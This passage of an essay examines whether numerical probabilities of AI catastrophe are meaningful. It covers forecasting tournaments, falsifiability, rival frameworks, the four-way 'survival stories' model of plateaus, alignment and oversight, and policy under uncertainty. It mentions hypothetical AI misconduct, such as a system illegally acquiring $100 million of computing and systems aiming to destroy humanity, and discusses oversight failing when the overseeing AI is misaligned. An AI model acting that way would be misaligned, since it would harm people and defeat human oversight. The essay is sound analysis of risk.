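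For the fourth, they imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe her, because skill at forecasting elections has no obvious connection with aliens.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons why the figures might be too low because they think those who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. Estimating the risk requires considering biases in both directions, though their rule may be fair for deciding on restrictions.

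### Could anything show that the number is wrong?

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes the more sweeping charge that a probability of AI catastrophe gives us no information about the world, because no outcome could show it to be wrong. In 1662 John Graunt used London's death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born there died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, the next year's records would have exposed the mistake. But if someone gives a 30% probability to an AI catastrophe and none happens, she can say that she gave 70% to that outcome, and if one does happen, she can say that she gave it 30%.

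As an argument about single outcomes, this is too broad, because it would also rule out a 30% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance that a single radium atom will decay within one half-life. People can test those probabilities only over many cases.

A single outcome can still favour one forecast over another. If the probability of extinction by 2100 is 95%, the probability of survival is 5%; if extinction is 0.38% likely, survival is 99.62% likely. Survival is about 20 times as likely on the second forecast, so if humanity reached 2100, that would be substantial evidence against the first. But it would barely distinguish a forecast of 0.38% from one of 3%, since survival is only 1.03 times as likely on the lower estimate. The objection that these forecasts can't be falsified is therefore nearly right about the low estimates that most experts and superforecasters in the tournament gave,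 but wrong about the very high ones. The evidence would come too late to guide decisions about AI in either case.

### Which premises does the defence meet?

Scott Alexander defends such probabilities in three ways. First, he argues that they are clearer than words. "Very unlikely" describes both people reaching Pluto by 2050 and people reaching the Andromeda galaxy by then, but the second would require overturning known physics. "Unlikely" could mean either a 5% or a 25% chance of a Mars landing, and a space agency might plan differently for each.

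This is a good answer to Narayanan and Kapoor's call for an end to "the charade of quantification", but it does not refute any of their four premises, because a clear statement can lack any support. They also doubt that numbers are always clear in practice. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as optimistic about technology because she put the probability of an AI catastrophe at only 15%, a figure many people would find terrifying.

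Alexander also argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much someone knows. He would answer "no" if asked whether vaccines cause autism, and also if asked whether drinking monkey blood does. Excellent studies support the first answer, while he gives the second only because there is no reason to think it does. People who want to know the basis for an answer can ask. Similarly, he regards "this scientist says 20%" as a way of directing people to the scientist's arguments.

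That answers the complaint that anyone who says "20%" is pretending to have precise knowledge. It doesn't answer any of the four premises, because Narayanan and Kapoor have done what Alexander suggests. They read the explanations that participants in the 2022 tournament gave for their figures, and found speculation about how AI might take over, with no quantitative models behind it. Alexander himself says that people hold probabilities about AI less firmly than probabilities about Mars or impeachment.

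His third point, that such numbers have worked for other one-off questions, weakens the argument most. Political forecasters also lack a clearly correct reference class, and the records of superforecasters show that they can do well without one. The second premise is therefore not enough on its own to establish the conclusion. The records also refute a broad version of the fourth premise, that nobody can show skill at predicting one-off events.

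They don't refute the narrower version, about extinction from AI, because the 2022 tournament showed that we can't tell from a good short-term record whose estimate of that risk to trust. They don't affect the third premise either, because a forecaster's record is no substitute for a theory.

The first premise, which Alexander doesn't discuss, is the easiest to doubt. A government may not need a well-founded estimate such as 3% to justify some precautions. It could be enough to have good reason, from experiments and arguments, to think that the risk is higher than one in a million, even though no reference class, theory or record supports a particular figure. Which precautions this could justify depends on how much they burden other people, and Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about legitimacy is strongest on this point.

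### When the same evidence fits rival theories

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from 2026, argues that the disagreement won't shrink as evidence about AI accumulates, unlike the disagreement between Ann and Bob, which shrank as they tossed a bent coin. It calls a probability *canonical* if it stays about the same whichever reasonable scientific framework one starts from. The probability of an asteroid impact is canonical because routine observations of orbits push everyone towards the same answer, but the essay holds that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not.

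The essay's example is a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Bostrom has compared building advanced AI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive will die of something if nothing changes. Yudkowsky replied with a parable in which AI is an approaching asteroid. The essay treats the two comparisons as frameworks, and assumes that theories in which AI leads to disaster are simple to state in one and complicated in the other. If people give simpler theories more weight, their starting probabilities depend on which framework they use.

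A small calculation with invented figures shows how much this can matter. Suppose high-risk theories imply a 50% probability of catastrophe and low-risk theories imply 1%. Someone who gives 90% of her weight to the high-risk theories has a credence of

0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 45.1%

Someone with the opposite weights has a credence of

0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 5.9%

Evidence that was 100 times as likely under the high-risk theories would bring these to about 50% and 46%. But according to the essay, another year without a catastrophe is almost equally likely under both kinds of theory, so neither person's probabilities change much.

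New evidence could even push the two people's credences further apart. Suppose a company's new model finds many unknown security flaws. In Yudkowsky's framework, as the essay imagines it, this shows that AI is outpacing human control. In Bostrom's, it may be the warning that leads governments to regulate AI in time. If the discovery doubled the first person's odds of catastrophe and halved the second person's, their credences would move to about 62% and 3%.

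The essay doesn't treat all probabilities as equally good. In its mathematical version, each extra binary digit needed to state a theory halves its starting weight, so a theory that takes 10 more digits than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Two frameworks can give the same theory different starting weights, but the length of a program that translates one framework into the other limits how much those weights can differ.

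A commenter objected with his own example, in which the inhabitants of a planet that has never been hit see a Moon-sized object heading straight for them. They have no past impacts to count, but they know enough physics to predict what will happen. He argued that the everyday world similarly contains a huge amount of evidence about algorithms, economics and politics, and that both sides of the AI debate rely on theories about these subjects, which others can question and test.

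The essay's author replied that the inhabitants agree on how an impact works, whereas people who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanism itself. If two theories predict everything seen so far equally well, careful thought about those observations cannot show which is right.

This reply is correct if the theories predict the same observations, which is doubtful for these frameworks. Someone who expects security scares to lead to regulation has made a prediction that could fail within a few years. The Cosmos Institute lists other claims that researchers can already test, such as whether bad behaviour that a model learns in one domain spreads to others. The reader has a good case that evidence can change people's views. The essay may still be right that the evidence available now is too weak to change them much, because a theory that is wrong about regulation in 2027 could still be right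 about the danger in 2060.

The essay's remedy is for the two sides to agree in advance on an event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on what that event would mean. Its example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources. If one side thinks this is likely within ten years and the other doesn't, observing whether it happens in that time would be informative.

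The essay also argues that some catastrophes cannot be defined precisely enough. Nobody could ever confirm a *permanent* loss of humanity's potential, because humanity might recover later. This is a problem for estimates of "existential risk", but not for the tournament's question about extinction by 2100.

### Four ways to survive

Another way to get a number is to break the question into parts. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways humanity could survive:

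- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable AI systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

In their model, humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. To find the probability of this, they multiply the probability that the first fails by the probability that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. With a 50% chance of success at each stage, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. They use "destroyed" to include a drastic fall in population or a loss of human autonomy, and they look ahead a few thousand years, so these figures aren't comparable with the tournament's.

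| | Technical plateau works | Cultural plateau works | Alignment works | Oversight works | All four fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment enthusiast | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's final figure is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, because their estimates differ ninefold at each of the four stages. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think that the strong optimist is too confident, and that the risk is at least about 5%. If there is an 80% probability that at least one of the two plateaus will work, the risk is below 5% only if the probability that alignment or oversight will work is above 75%, since 20% × 25% = 5%.

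Grossi accepts the formula but objects to the 50% for oversight. People would probably use AI to oversee AI, and that works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. Suppose half of oversight's 50% comes from methods that need aligned AI. By the time oversight matters in this model, alignment has already failed, so only the other 25% is left. Oversight then fails with a probability of 75%, and the product becomes

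0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%

That is 1.5 times 6.25%, though Grossi describes the increase as roughly 33%. If a third kind of oversight depends on a successful ban, and all three kinds are equally likely, only a third of the 50% remains, and the product rises to 10.4%.

The calculation shows how easy it is to give a conditional probability without accounting for the condition. But the new figures rely on the principle of indifference, as Grossi acknowledges, and they change with how many kinds of oversight he distinguishes. Someone who had already allowed for the failure of alignment when she chose 50% has no reason to lower that figure.

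His second objection is that there may be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. If we add a fifth category for these and give it a 50% probability of working, the risk falls from 6.25% to 3.125%. If the category instead contains four separate ways, each with a 50% probability of working, the risk falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that we can't sensibly give the risk a number or even a range.

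The part about a range goes too far, because additional ways to survive can only lower the risk within this model. Someone who accepts the four original figures still has a range, from 0% to 6.25%. Kate Vredenburgh gives a stronger reason to doubt the upper limit in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. She points out that AI could endanger humanity gradually, by making economies, armies and governments more fragile until some shock brings them down together, much as banks had become fragile before a financial crisis. That could happen even if AI never becomes extremely powerful. The model treats a technical plateau as safe, but if the probability of disaster after one were 4%, the risk would rise by 0.5 × 4%, or 2 percentage points.

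The factors can also depend on what people do about them. In one of Grossi's examples, an attempted ban makes oversight less likely to work because it cuts off funding for AI research, and the methods for controlling powerful AI are out of date when it arrives anyway.

### Acting without an agreed number

A government can't wait for these disputes to end, because doing nothing is also a decision. The Cosmos Institute notes that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. It recommends treating AI in a similar way:

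- Fund several approaches at once.
- Decide in advance which observable harms would trigger a response.
- Start with cheap measures that are easy to reverse.
- Require visible results before spending more.
- Keep the ability to change course.

Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favour policies that suit a range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a policy should also do well if the risk turns out to be high.

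Another reader asked what the probability assumes about human action. An asteroid's path doesn't depend on us until we try to change it, so we can ask how likely an impact is if we do nothing. AI has no comparable do-nothing case, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a product that sells. A government needs to know how much a policy would change the probability, and a single figure for P(doom) doesn't show this.

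Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and a safety programme would remove a hundredth of whatever risk there is. If the risk is p, the programme's expected benefit is

p × 0.01 × $100 trillion = p × $1 trillion

At a cost of $1 billion, the programme is worth having if p is above 0.1%, so someone who puts p at 0.38% and someone who puts it at 3% can both support it without agreeing on a number. At a cost of $10 billion, p has to be above 1%, so they disagree, and an agreed number would make the decision easier.

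This kind of calculation stops being useful if the possible loss is large enough, because even a tiny risk then justifies the spending. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live could estimate the loss to be a billion times larger, which would make the $10 billion programme worth funding even at a risk of one in 100 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a possible infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely it is that God exists.

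Defenders of numerical probabilities can object that a government that acts without stating a probability is relying on a rough one anyway. If it pays for the $1 billion programme but refuses the $10 billion one, it is acting as if the risk were between 0.1% and 1%. The objection is partly right, but the implied range depends on the other assumptions. If the government thinks the programme would remove only a thousandth of the risk, the same two decisions imply a range of 1% to 10%.

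Replacing expected values with a rule of caution still requires probabilities. Vredenburgh roughly describes the precautionary principle as a rule against policies that have a "suitable likelihood" of very serious harm. Someone has to decide what likelihood is suitable, and whether to apply the rule to each decision separately or to many together. If the limit is 1%, a decision to release one slightly better AI system that adds a 0.01% risk is well below it. But a thousand such decisions, if their risks are independent, carry a combined risk of about 9.5%.

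Decisions usually imply a range of probabilities, and a range is often enough. But parts of the same government may work against each other if their decisions imply ranges that don't overlap. For example, one department might fund safety research as if the risk were above 1%, while another subsidises faster development as if it were below 0.1%. Writing down the two ranges would at least show the officials what they disagree about.
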